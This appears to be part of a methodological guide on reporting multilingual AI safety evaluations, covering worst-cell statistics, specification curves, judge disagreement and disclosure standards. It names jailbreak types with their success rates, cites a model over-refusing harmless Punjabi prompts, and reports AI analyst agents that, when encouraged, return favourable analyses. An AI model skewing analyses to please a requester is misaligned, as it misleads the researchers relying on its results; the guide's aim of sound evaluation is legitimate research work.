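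| Cells | 50 prompts each | 200 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| 240 | 23% | 16% | 13% |

Two grids' worst cells are therefore comparable only if the grids have similar numbers of cells and prompts. Suppose the worst of eight languages fails on 26 of 200 prompts, or 13%. The team has three ways to report it honestly:

- **Simultaneous intervals.** Widening all eight intervals with a Bonferroni correction gives 8% to 21% for this language. This suits a table in which readers will compare every language.
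- **A bound on the worst true rate.** The team can use the highest of the eight upper bounds uncorrected, for the same reason as in a claim that every cell is safe. The lower limit does need the correction, because the team picked the highest observed rate. With a 2.5% risk at each end, the worst true rate is between 8% and 18%.
- **Fresh data.** Retesting on new prompts removes the exaggeration, as it does for a best cell. However, another language may truly be worse, so this can understate the worst rate in the grid.

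A cell tested on few prompts can determine the bound. A language with one failure in 20 prompts has an upper limit of 24%, so it would set the bound even though its observed rate is only 5%. That is a reason to collect more data for that language rather than drop it, which would only hide the problem.

Some extreme cells are clearly not due to chance. In *IndicSafe*, Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the 125 harmless prompts in Punjabi. Even after correcting for 120 combinations of model and language, the lower confidence bound on that rate is about 47%, far above the next-highest observed rate of 33.6%.

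How finely the team divides its grid matters as much as noise does. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest score in *AIR-BENCH Live* among models that answered for themselves, 0.89, but it scores 0.21 on prompts about automated decision-making. In the government exercise, the average acceptability rates were 85.1% and 73.7%, but the models' performance fell to 20% on French jailbreaking prompts that manipulate the format of the answer.

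Summaries that require every cell to agree are just as sensitive to the number of cells. *IndicSafe* reports as its main result that cross-language agreement is only 12.8%, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that identical prompts get different safety judgments in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. The 12.8% counts only prompts where all 12 languages match, though many readers will take it to describe a switch from one language to another. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match for about 12% of prompts, while any two languages would agree on at least 70%. A looser measure of consistency in the same paper ranges from 58% to 85% across models.

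The judge probably lowers the 12.8% further. Its instructions say a safe answer may contain an appropriate refusal, but they also offer "refusal" as a separate label, so the same refusal could get different labels in two languages. If the judge independently mislabelled 5% of answers, even a perfectly consistent model would get matching labels in all 12 languages for only 54% of prompts. Safety seems to vary between these languages, but 12.8% is a poor measure of how much.

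### When to use an average and when to use the worst case

An average is the right target when harms add up and the mix of uses is roughly known. A company that wants to predict how many harmful answers its model will give next month needs an average weighted by its own traffic.

The worst case matters when someone can choose the cell, as an attacker can, or when good results in one cell don't make up for bad results in another. A model's safety in French doesn't help someone using it in Kiswahili, so a claim that the model is safe in every language depends on its result in the language where it does worst.

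Many safety papers need to report both an average and a worst case. If the worst cell is too noisy, the team can report the average of the worst tenth of cells, which is steadier, although selecting the worst cells still inflates it. The team should choose that fraction in advance.

### Templates for the abstract and the main figure

An abstract can report a grid fairly in two or three sentences:

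> Across [number and names of models, languages and prompt sets; how the cells were chosen and weighted], [method] changed [outcome] from [a] to [b], a difference of [estimate] ([95% interval, and what it covers]). Changes for individual [models or languages] ranged from [lowest] to [highest], with [exceptions]. The worst cell had a rate of [rate] ([interval]).

For the invented grid, the summary would read: "The defence cut the mean failure rate from 30% to 24% across all 240 planned comparisons (six models, eight languages and five prompt sets, weighted equally). The 95% interval for this change, allowing for retraining the same models, is −8.5 to −3.5 points. Changes for individual models ranged from −14 to +8 points, and model F became less safe. With the defence, the highest failure rate in any cell was 61% of prompts (interval for the highest true rate 48% to 67%)."

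The template is most useful when a short summary would hide exceptions. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often six open models prefer a reply that endorses the user's opinion, whether or not the opinion is right. They describe a "universal" effect, in which this tendency rises sharply both in low-resource languages and in languages almost absent from training. All six models show the sharp rise in the languages almost absent from training. In the low-resource languages, however, the change ranges from −1.0 to +24.8 points, and two models show almost none, as the body of the paper explains.

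A fuller summary would be: "Sycophancy averaged 21 points higher in five languages almost absent from training than in 19 high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11 to 36 points across the six models, with a 95% interval for the mean of 11 to 31, treating the models as a sample. In 14 low-resource languages, sycophancy averaged 10 points higher than in the high-resource languages, but two models showed almost no increase."

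For the main figure, a dot plot works better than a bar chart of averages:

- Give each model a row and put the change in percentage points on the horizontal axis, with a vertical line at zero.
- Draw every cell as a faint dot, so that the invented grid has 40 dots in each row.
- Add each model's average with its interval, and put the overall average in a separate row at the bottom.
- Use a different symbol for saturated cells and print the number of missing cells beside each row.
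- Beside the plot, show each model's average and worst failure rate with the defence, because a large improvement can still leave a high rate.
- State the weights, the number of prompts per cell and the meaning of the intervals in the caption.

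## Specification curves and the choices made in analysis

The 6-point improvement in the invented grid depends on choices the team made after the models had answered: a judge, a score above which an answer counts as unsafe, a rule for blocked answers, a set of weights and a statistical model. A specification is one complete set of such choices. A specification curve plots the estimates from all defensible specifications, sorted by size, and shows the choices behind each one. This kind of work is known more broadly as multiverse analysis.

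### Cells and specifications

Each cell in the grid tests the defence under different conditions, while each specification is a different way of analysing the same saved answers to settle one question. Tables of the two can look alike because both come from combining options, but disagreements within them mean different things. If the defence helps model A in Hindi and harms model F in Zulu, both results can be true, and the difference is a finding. If the defence cuts harmful answers by 6 points according to one judge and by nothing according to another, at least one judge is wrong.

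In practice, a choice can be treated as an experimental condition if it requires new answers from the models, such as a new temperature, a second training seed or a larger number of attempts. Rescoring the old answers, dropping some of them and reweighting the languages are analysis choices because they use answers already collected.

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson and Pfisterer, 2023) varied both how to build a system that predicts who has public health insurance and how to evaluate it. Changing only the evaluation choices gave vastly different fairness scores for the same model.

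Some analysis choices also change the quantity being estimated. Weighting by prompt and weighting by language estimate different averages, as the previous section showed. If researchers specify which average their claim is about, only one of the two weightings is appropriate.

### Building the curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, set out the method, and Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, developed a close relative. For a safety grid it goes like this:

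1. List every choice between the saved answers and the headline number, and the reasonable options for each.
2. Form all the combinations, then remove any that are invalid, contradictory or redundant. Steegen and colleagues began with 180 combinations for one study and removed 60 that contradicted themselves.
3. Run everything that remains. If there are too many combinations, run a random sample of a few thousand.
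4. Sort the estimates and plot them with their intervals. Underneath, give each option a row and mark the specifications that use it.
5. Report the specifications that failed to run. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, point out that researchers often switch settings when a complicated model fails and seldom mention it.

Suppose the invented team wants to make a claim about ordinary users but doesn't know which languages they speak. It can weight the eight languages equally or by their number of speakers. A provider's filter blocked some prompts, and the team can count those as safe or drop them. It also has three judges. One is a keyword rule that calls an answer unsafe if it contains no stock refusal phrase, one is a small classifier trained on human preferences, and one is a large language model with written scoring instructions. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12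 specifications:

| Cut in failure rate (points) | Judge | Blocked prompts | Language weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | Keyword | Dropped | Equal |
| −0.8 | Keyword | Safe | Equal |
| −0.6 | Keyword | Dropped | Speakers |
| 0.5 | Keyword | Safe | Speakers |
| 3.7 | Classifier | Dropped | Equal |
| 4.4 | Classifier | Safe | Equal |
| 4.6 | Classifier | Dropped | Speakers |
| 5.2 | Language model | Dropped | Equal |
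| 5.3 | Classifier | Safe | Speakers |
| 6.0 | Language model | Safe | Equal |
| 6.3 | Language model | Dropped | Speakers |
| 7.1 | Language model | Safe | Speakers |

The 6.0 figure is the team's original headline result. To find out which choice matters most, the team averages the estimates for each option. The averages are 6.2 points with the language model as judge, 4.5 with the classifier and −0.7 with the keyword rule, a range of almost 7 points. Changing the weights or how blocked prompts are treated moves the average by only about 1 point.

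The next step is to read the answers the judges disagree on. Perhaps the defended models decline by changing the subject, which the keyword rule counts as a failure.

Steegen and colleagues similarly reanalyzed a published finding that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single (p = 0.012). They found a significant effect in only 7 of the 120 remaining combinations of analysis choices. In a second study by the original researchers, the results depended heavily on whether women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single. A better-worded question would have removed that choice.

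### Testing the curve as a whole

Nine of the 12 estimates favour the defence, but that doesn't make the defence 75% likely to work. All 12 come from the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

Simonsohn and colleagues use a permutation test. The team shuffles the labels of the two arms prompt by prompt, as in the Westfall–Young method described earlier. It then recalculates all 12 estimates, summarises the curve with one number, such as the median estimate, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled grids whose median is at least as far from zero as the real grid's median. Simonsohn and colleagues also test the share of estimates with the same sign, and the share that both have that sign and are significant.

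Researchers applied specification curve analysis to a study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The original analysis was one of 1,728 that they considered reasonable. Of these, 1,704 gave a positive estimate, but that level of agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.156). Only 37 estimates were individually significant, and 425 of 500 shuffled datasets produced at least that many significant estimates (p = 0.85).

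In a second example, on racial discrimination in hiring, all 90 specifications showed that applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls from employers. The agreement in sign was again weak evidence (p = 0.125), because shuffled data often produce complete agreement too. This time, though, shuffled data almost never produced a median gap as large as the observed 3.1 percentage points (p < 0.002). The size of the median is therefore a more useful statistic for a safety grid than the count of favourable estimates.

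The test also works when the p-values from individual specifications are unreliable. In a simulation for the published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), five regressions each gave a false positive more than 40% of the time because the data violated their assumptions. Testing the five together by resampling the data kept the false-positive rate at or just above 5%.

The team must shuffle labels at the level its claim covers. Swapping them prompt by prompt tests whether the defence changed anything in these trained copies. To test a claim about models in general, the team has to swap the labels for whole models, and with six models there are only 64 arrangements. In 8 of the 64, the mean change is at least as large as the original 6-point estimate in either direction, so p = 0.125. This agrees with the wide interval from the mixed-effects analysis.

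### How much the judge matters

The gap between judges in the worked example is modest by the standards of published attack studies. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests, making 150 cases per attack. They scored the results with a keyword rule, a trained classifier and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions, which ask how specific and convincing an answer is. These are the attack success rates:

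| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the strongest attack according to the first two judges and the weakest according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword rule counts it as a success. The classifier counted far more successes than the language model for translation and far fewer for fictional scenarios, so the judges differ in more than strictness.

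The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% isn't entirely due to the judges. Translation produced four answers per request. The keyword rule counted a success if any of the four passed, the classifier scored one answer chosen by a separate scorer, and the language model scored all four, with the highest score counting. Nobody validated the three judges on these answers either. But the language model's low rate can't come from scoring fewer answers, and the translated-back requests make its figure much more believable than the keyword rule's.

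Nguyen and colleagues also sent each unmodified request to one model 100 times. Every request succeeded at least once under the keyword rule, and half did under the language model's grading. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%.

The wording of a judge's instructions can also matter. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* gives a cleaner comparison because one judge model scored the same saved answers under all 12 wordings. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even wordings with the same structure and style produced rates that differed by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points.

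Much of this movement probably comes from requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the test. Their rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category's rate moved by more than 5.4. A team studying dangerous chemistry could therefore worry much less about wording than the overall range suggests. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which wording is best.

Judges that agree on one kind of harm may disagree on another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares judges on six safety criteria instead of a single safe-or-unsafe label, and finds that their disagreement varies with both the criterion and the type of harm.

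Averages can also hide changes in individual verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Repeating the default set-up at temperature zero moved the overall score by about one point but changed the verdict (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first moved the score by half a point and changed 26.9% of verdicts, but most of those changes would probably have happened on a rerun without the new instruction.

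A team should therefore run each judge twice with unchanged instructions before attributing a difference to the instructions. Rerunning only the main judge isn't enough, because some judges are more repeatable than others. In Yorke's study, set-ups that returned only a verdict, without reasoning, changed 2% to 7% of outcomes on a rerun, though being repeatable doesn't make them more accurate. A flat specification curve shows that the average is stable, but it doesn't establish an existence claim, which requires showing that a particular answer is harmful.

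Some papers already report results under more than one judge. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on a defence for long conversations, does so because its judges agreed only moderately on individual answers.

### AI analysts with the same data

Until recently, measuring how much analysis choices matter meant recruiting dozens of teams and giving them all the same data. AI agents have made this much easier. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models. Each agent got one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. Another model then audited the analyses and accepted 3,303 of them.

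Even the accepted analyses disagreed. For a hypothesis about television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. Agents encouraged to search for supporting results declared their hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible, depending on the dataset. Only telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible had a much smaller effect. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

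This is a risk for safety teams that let an agent write their analysis. An agent asked to "find where the defence works" may return a defensible specification that it would not otherwise have chosen, and a reader can't tell from the code alone that the request influenced the choice.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same financial data and six hypotheses. For trading volume, the choice between measuring in dollars and measuring in shares explained 95% of the variance between agents' estimates. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's work is therefore poor evidence that a result is robust.

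Gao and Xiao then used agents to build specification curves for ten published management, finance and economics studies. One agent listed the choices and another removed the invalid ones before anyone saw an estimate. The share of valid specifications with the published sign ranged from 22% to 100% for the studies' main conclusions. The share that were also significant was much lower, from 0% to 78%. Part of that drop comes from stricter standard errors, so a result that lost significance isn't necessarily false. The cost was tens of dollars per paper, which makes it hard for a team with saved answers to argue that a curve is too expensive.

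### Objections to specification curves

The main objection is that specifications aren't equally good, and a long list can hide the right answer among bad ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) showed this in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They first combined every option they could think of, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% were significant. A researcher would probably have concluded that inflammation had no effect on depression.

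They then kept only the options they could justify. This left two sets of six specifications, which differed in whether they adjusted for fatigue. In the set that matched how they had generated the data, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, about what one would expect with imperfect measures of inflammation. In the other set, none was significant. The original curve had combined these two sets, which reflect a real disagreement about the analysis, with more than a thousand specifications that could not be justified.

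Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting the choices before running anything. If the options are equally good, they belong on the same curve. If one is clearly better, the researcher should drop the others. If nobody knows which is better and the difference could matter, each option should get its own curve, and the researcher should treat the comparison as exploratory.

In the invented grid, this would probably remove the keyword rule, because the claim is about harmful help and the absence of a refusal phrase is a poor measure of that. The eight remaining estimates run from 3.7 to 7.1 points, and all favour the defence. But the team would be dropping the only judge that produced unfavourable results, so it needs a reason that doesn't depend on those results. It could have people label a few hundred answers without knowing which arm they came from, then drop any judge whose accuracy falls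 below a limit set in advance.

Padding can change the apparent result in either direction. Suppose the team kept the keyword rule and added three more keyword lists that behaved the same way. It would have 24 specifications, and the median would fall from 4.5 points to about zero, although the defence had not changed. Adding several near-copies of the language-model judge would raise the median instead. The median of a curve and the share of specifications that agree therefore mean little unless the reader knows how the team chose the specifications.

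A team chooses which analyses to list, so it can bias the list. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this, and say that only an expert can decide which analyses are reasonable, that experts will disagree, and that no list will be complete. But they argue that it is harder to rig a whole family of analyses unnoticed than to pick one favourable analysis. If two researchers disagree, each can publish a specification curve. Readers can then see whether the two disagree about which analyses are valid or merely reported different results from much the same list.

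Preregistering the list helps too. Steegen and colleagues note that an ordinary preregistration commits a team to only one arbitrary combination, whose result may still be unusual. Linde and colleagues suggest registering a small set of the most important combinations, partly because each extra one takes computing time. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) has outside researchers propose the options, since a team working alone can selectively add or omit them.

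These replies seem good enough to justify a short specification curve in most safety papers. Ten or twenty specifications, each with a stated reason, will usually be more informative than several hundred. The preregistered specification should remain the main analysis, with the curve beside it to show how much the result depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently.

### Errors that every specification shares

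All the specifications use the same answers, so none of them can reveal a problem with those answers. If a translator softened the harmful requests in Zulu, every estimate for Zulu will be too favourable. If the team trained each defended model only once and happened to get an unusually good copy, all 12 estimates will overstate the training recipe's effect. They could cluster tightly around 6 points even if the recipe's true average effect is 3 points.

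The spread of a curve also doesn't measure sampling noise, so the range from its lowest to highest estimate is not a confidence interval. Each point needs its own interval that accounts for the groups of translated prompts.

Judges can share mistakes too. Three language models with similar training may all misread slang in the same language, or all mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one. If they do this more often in one arm, they will agree on an improvement that doesn't exist. Adding similar judges won't fix this. The team needs people who know the language and the subject to label a random sample of answers from each arm, including answers on which every judge agreed.

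## What to publish with a grid, and how a reader should check it

A reader who has only a table of average failure rates can't do most of the checks described so far, such as comparing the two arms prompt by prompt, grouping the translations of one request or trying a different set of weights. These checks need the individual results, which a team that has run a grid already has.

### The record

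The invented team, which planned 480 cells and collected 96,000 answers, should publish two data files. The first has one row for every planned cell, including cells that crashed or that the team dropped, with the reason for each. Readers can multiply together the number of levels in each factor and check that the file has 480 rows. The second has one row for every answer, with the judge's label and codes for the model, arm, language, prompt and seeds. All translations of a prompt share a code.

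The second file would be about 10 megabytes at 100 bytes a row. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepts up to 100 megabytes of supplementary material with a submission, so file size is no reason to leave it out.

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Every planned cell, with failed and dropped ones marked | To see whether an average leaves out bad results |
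| The label of every answer | To recalculate intervals, weights and combined rates |
| Training seeds and sampling seeds | To see which cells share a training run |
| Exact model versions and the dates of the runs | Providers change models without changing their names |
| The judge's version, its instructions and its error rates in each arm | To correct the failure rates |
| The number of set-ups tried, including pilots | To estimate how much selection inflated the best result |
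| Deviations from the plan | To see which choices the team made after seeing results |
| Analysis code and software versions | To find mistakes that a written description would hide |

Software versions are easy to overlook. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice exam because two teams used different testing software. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent), and one scaffold had since changed version. After spending an afternoon on the reports, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

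The judge's errors need to be listed separately for each arm. If a judge labels a share f of safe answers as unsafe and misses a share m of unsafe ones, a standard correction from medical testing is:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose the measured rates are 30% for the baseline and 24% for the defence, and the judge has a false positive rate f of 10% and a miss rate m of 5% in both arms. The corrected rates are 23.5% and 16.5%, so the improvement grows from 6 points to about 7. But if the defended model's refusals are easier to recognise and f is only 4% in that arm, its corrected rate is 22.0% and the improvement is only 1.6 points. A single accuracy figure for the judge would not show that f differs between the arms.

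### What a table of averages can't show

In the comparison used earlier, the baseline fails on 66 of 200 prompts and the defended model on 54. A table of averages would print 33% and 27%. At least three quite different sets of results would give those two numbers:

| Both fail | Only the baseline fails | Only the defended model fails | Standard error of the 6-point gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
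| 54 | 12 | 0 | 1.7 points | 2.7 to 9.3 |
| 42 | 24 | 12 | 3.0 points | 0.2 to 11.8 |
| 18 | 48 | 36 | 4.6 points | −3.0 to 15.0 |

In the first row, the defence fixes 12 prompts and breaks none. In the last row, it fixes 48 and breaks 36, and the data no longer show that it helps on average. A company considering the defence would want to read those 36 prompts, but couldn't tell from the averages that they exist.

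Individual results can also expose faults in the data. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, and compared their scores with the official ones item by item. On one test, the official answers from the model Pythia were all empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. In a safety grid, the same fault could make a model look very safe, because a judge would probably label an empty answer safe. On another test, the official run and the rerun used different examples because the row order had changed somewhere in the data processing.

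### What existing standards require

Authors submitting to NeurIPS must complete a checklist, which the conference introduced in 2021 (NeurIPS, 2021). Recht (2025) traces how the checklist's question on statistics grew in *standard error of what now*. In 2021, authors had to say whether they reported error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". By 2023, they could instead report "other information about the statistical significance" of the experiments. Recht dislikes the additions but thinks the original question was reasonable, because some methods give stable results and others vary wildly between runs.

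The broader wording lets a team answer "yes" even if it trained each model only once and its intervals reflect only variation across prompts. The question also covers only the results in the paper, so the answer doesn't show which cells the team left out.

The *paper information checklist* also lets authors answer "no" with a justification, such as that error bars would take too much computing. Enforcement seems light. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload code but doesn't require it, and tells reviewers to "feel free" to use the checklist. AISTATS, a smaller conference, doesn't reject submissions without a checklist, though accepted papers need one in their final version. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language processing conferences, bases its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version.

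*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more specific standard, with 28 criteria for how AI companies report tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons when they publish new models. A company should state the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and whether it compared an automated judge with human graders. It should also say what result would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered that in advance. All of this has to be in the report itself. However, none of the 28 summary questions requires per-prompt results, and the standard doesn't cover red teaming.

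*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for scientists who use machine learning, based on a consensus of 19 researchers in several fields. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025; last revised June 2026) recommends publishing logs of the interactions with a model, checking its outputs against human judgement and including an open model as a baseline. An open model would help a safety grid too, because outsiders can still run it after a provider has withdrawn the commercial ones.

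*Every Eval Ever* comes closest to the record described above. It provides a common file format for results, an optional second file for individual prompts and answers, and tools that convert the output of three widely used testing programs. Contributors can't alter a record once the project has accepted it, so conflicting results stay visible side by side and corrections are explicit. But the format describes only the runs that someone chose to submit, so a team could try 20 set-ups, submit one, and still have a valid record.

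Navaie's proposed Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment goes furthest. Papers score 0, 1 or 2 on each of its eight principles. To get full marks for reporting, researchers must publish failures and null results alongside successes, and either name their main outcomes in advance or justify choosing them later. Full marks for verification require an independent check of the central claim, or at least a release designed for outsiders to attack, with a clear procedure for doing so. The requirements increase with the stakes, so researchers proposing an early idea only have to label conjectures, list uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest, while a claim that would justify releasing a model has to meet all eight principles.

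### What papers disclose in practice

Navaie tried out five yes-or-no markers on ten alignment papers:

| Marker | Papers that met it, of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0% to 28% |

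Navaie has limited evidence for concluding that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. One person coded all ten papers, and the interval includes rates above one in four. The marker also covers only replications, audits and outside red-team studies that the paper itself cites, so it misses any that came later. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

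Navaie also applied the full scoring system to eight influential papers, and all eight scored zero on the principle that covers full reporting, conflicts of interest and corrections. The text describes scores for independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but the averages in the paper's table are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. A score of 1 means the original team checked its work thoroughly and nobody else did. Outside checks were scarce in both exercises, but the papers got more credit for internal checks in the second. A second coder scored only three of the eight papers.

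Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked at 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for AI agents and four for older kinds of test. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of up to five kinds of disclosure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models or identified the exact software environment. Several gave a label for the environment, but a label can later point to different software.

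These averages are rough, because a single auditor did the scoring and didn't always apply the same rule. Two of the agent papers, AgentBench and SWE-bench, state how they sampled answers and how many attempts they allowed but omit the software that ran the open models, yet one received 1 for its settings and the other 0.5. An older benchmark got full marks for cost because it reported the computing used in training, while SWE-bench reported training time and got zero. The finding that running costs were missing doesn't depend on such judgements. These papers introduce benchmarks, though, so a typical safety grid may disclose more or less than they do.

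Larger collections have similar gaps. Batzner and colleagues gathered results in 31 formats and found that, on average, 23% of the records in a format included the temperature setting. Some of the missing settings may have been in the original source but lost when someone copied the score.

Even when a paper publishes its materials, readers often can't reproduce its results. Baltes and colleagues cite a review by Angermeir and colleagues of 85 software engineering papers built around language models. Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and supplied their materials, only five had packages complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Those results may still have been right, since the models may have changed in the meantime, but nobody can confirm them now.

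### Whether such rules change results

The best evidence on preregistration comes from outside AI. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. In psychology, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept before anyone has collected the data. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

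Neither comparison was randomised. Later heart drugs had to compete with better existing treatment, and psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure of. Still, the differences are very large, and selective reporting is the most likely explanation for much of them.

Evidence for checklists in machine learning is weaker. Pineau and colleagues found that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019, when the conference introduced a code policy and a reproducibility checklist together. This increase in disclosure doesn't show that the results became more reliable. As Navaie notes, nobody has tested whether the Epistemic Code improves research. Navaie proposes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts it for one group of projects and compares them with another group.

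### Costs and partial remedies

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating only the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding expensive agent tests and failed attempts. This expense is a reason to publish individual results, which can save other teams from repeating the runs. It is also a fair reason not to retrain every model, but a team that trains each model once should limit its claim to those copies.

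An outside group can also rerun a random sample of cells. In the invented grid, rerunning 24 of the 480 cells would take 4,800 answers. If 48 cells were badly wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. If only five were wrong, the chance would be about 23%, so a rerun of this size can reveal widespread problems but would probably miss isolated ones. Someone other than the authors should draw the sample, after the results are public.

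**Hazardous material.** A team can usually publish labels without publishing harmful answers. But if the labels are attached to well-known prompts, an attacker could learn which requests work on which model, so the team may need to replace the prompt names with random codes. Readers can still use the codes to pair the arms and group the translations.

For the rest, Navaie proposes four levels of release: fully public, public with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed publication. A committee that includes someone independent of the study would choose the level, publish its members' names and the reason for any restriction, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies show withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print its statement in the report. A reader then has to trust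 that body, which is better than trusting the company alone.

Navaie compares AI companies with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects without revealing how they make the drug. A developer could likewise publish every test result and keep its training method secret. Outsiders couldn't retrain the model, so the results would support a claim about the released model but provide little evidence about the method. The code also requires researchers to disclose any access that a replicator would lack.

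McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. The companion study *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025, written before the standard existed. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria compared, and none met the other seven, which include giving a sample question and saying what result would overturn the conclusion.

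One of their examples shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor o1. It had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version, which requires finding every correct answer, the test's developers found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no more capable than the old one.

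To make empty compliance riskier, Navaie suggests random checks of published materials, independent reruns of claims chosen by lottery, and a public list of errors and corrections. Funders would set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Without such support, the extra work would fall hardest on small teams, and a company that adopted the code alone would bear costs that its competitors avoid.

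Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose an easier method, in which testing software writes the record automatically. They suggest this because every zero in their audit came from an omission rather than a false statement. For two agent programs, they supply additions of about 30 lines that save the settings after each run. If the software also logs crashed and abandoned runs, a team can hide those runs only by deliberately deleting them.

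### Checking a paper in ten minutes

A reader can follow this procedure using only the paper and its appendices. A sign of trouble usually means that the evidence supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes, but it doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

1. **Copy out the main claim (one minute).** Decide whether it says that some cell fails, that a method helps on average, that every cell is safe or that one system beats another. Trouble: "up to", or "most models" without a count.
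2. **Count the cells (one minute).** Multiply the numbers of models, languages, prompt sets and methods, and compare the product with the results in the tables. Trouble: missing cells without a reason, or a list of models that changes from table to table.
3. **Find out what the sample size counts (one minute).** Look for the number of independent prompts, models and training runs. Trouble: error bars based on every answer, when many answers share a prompt or a training run.
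4. **Look at the baseline (one minute).** Check that it had as many attempts and as much tuning as the new method. Trouble: the only comparison is with an unmodified model, or with a score copied from an older paper.
5. **Look up the judge (one minute).** Find its version and its agreement with people. Trouble: nobody checked it on answers from both arms, or the check was in English and the claim covers ten languages.
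6. **Estimate the noise (two minutes).** For two arms with n independent prompts each, divide 140 by √n. This gives the rough 95% margin, in percentage points, for a difference between failure rates near 50%, and it is on the cautious side for other rates. With 200 prompts it is 10 points. For a cell with no failures, divide 300 by n to get the highest plausible failure rate as a percentage. Trouble: the headline difference is smaller than the margin, and the authors haven't compared the arms prompt by prompt or averaged over many cells.
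7. **Look for bad results (one minute).** Find the worst cell and any model that the method harmed. Krishnamachari considers a short account of where a method doesn't help more credible than an unbroken run of wins. Trouble: the method wins everywhere, or the abstract uses a different measure from the main table.
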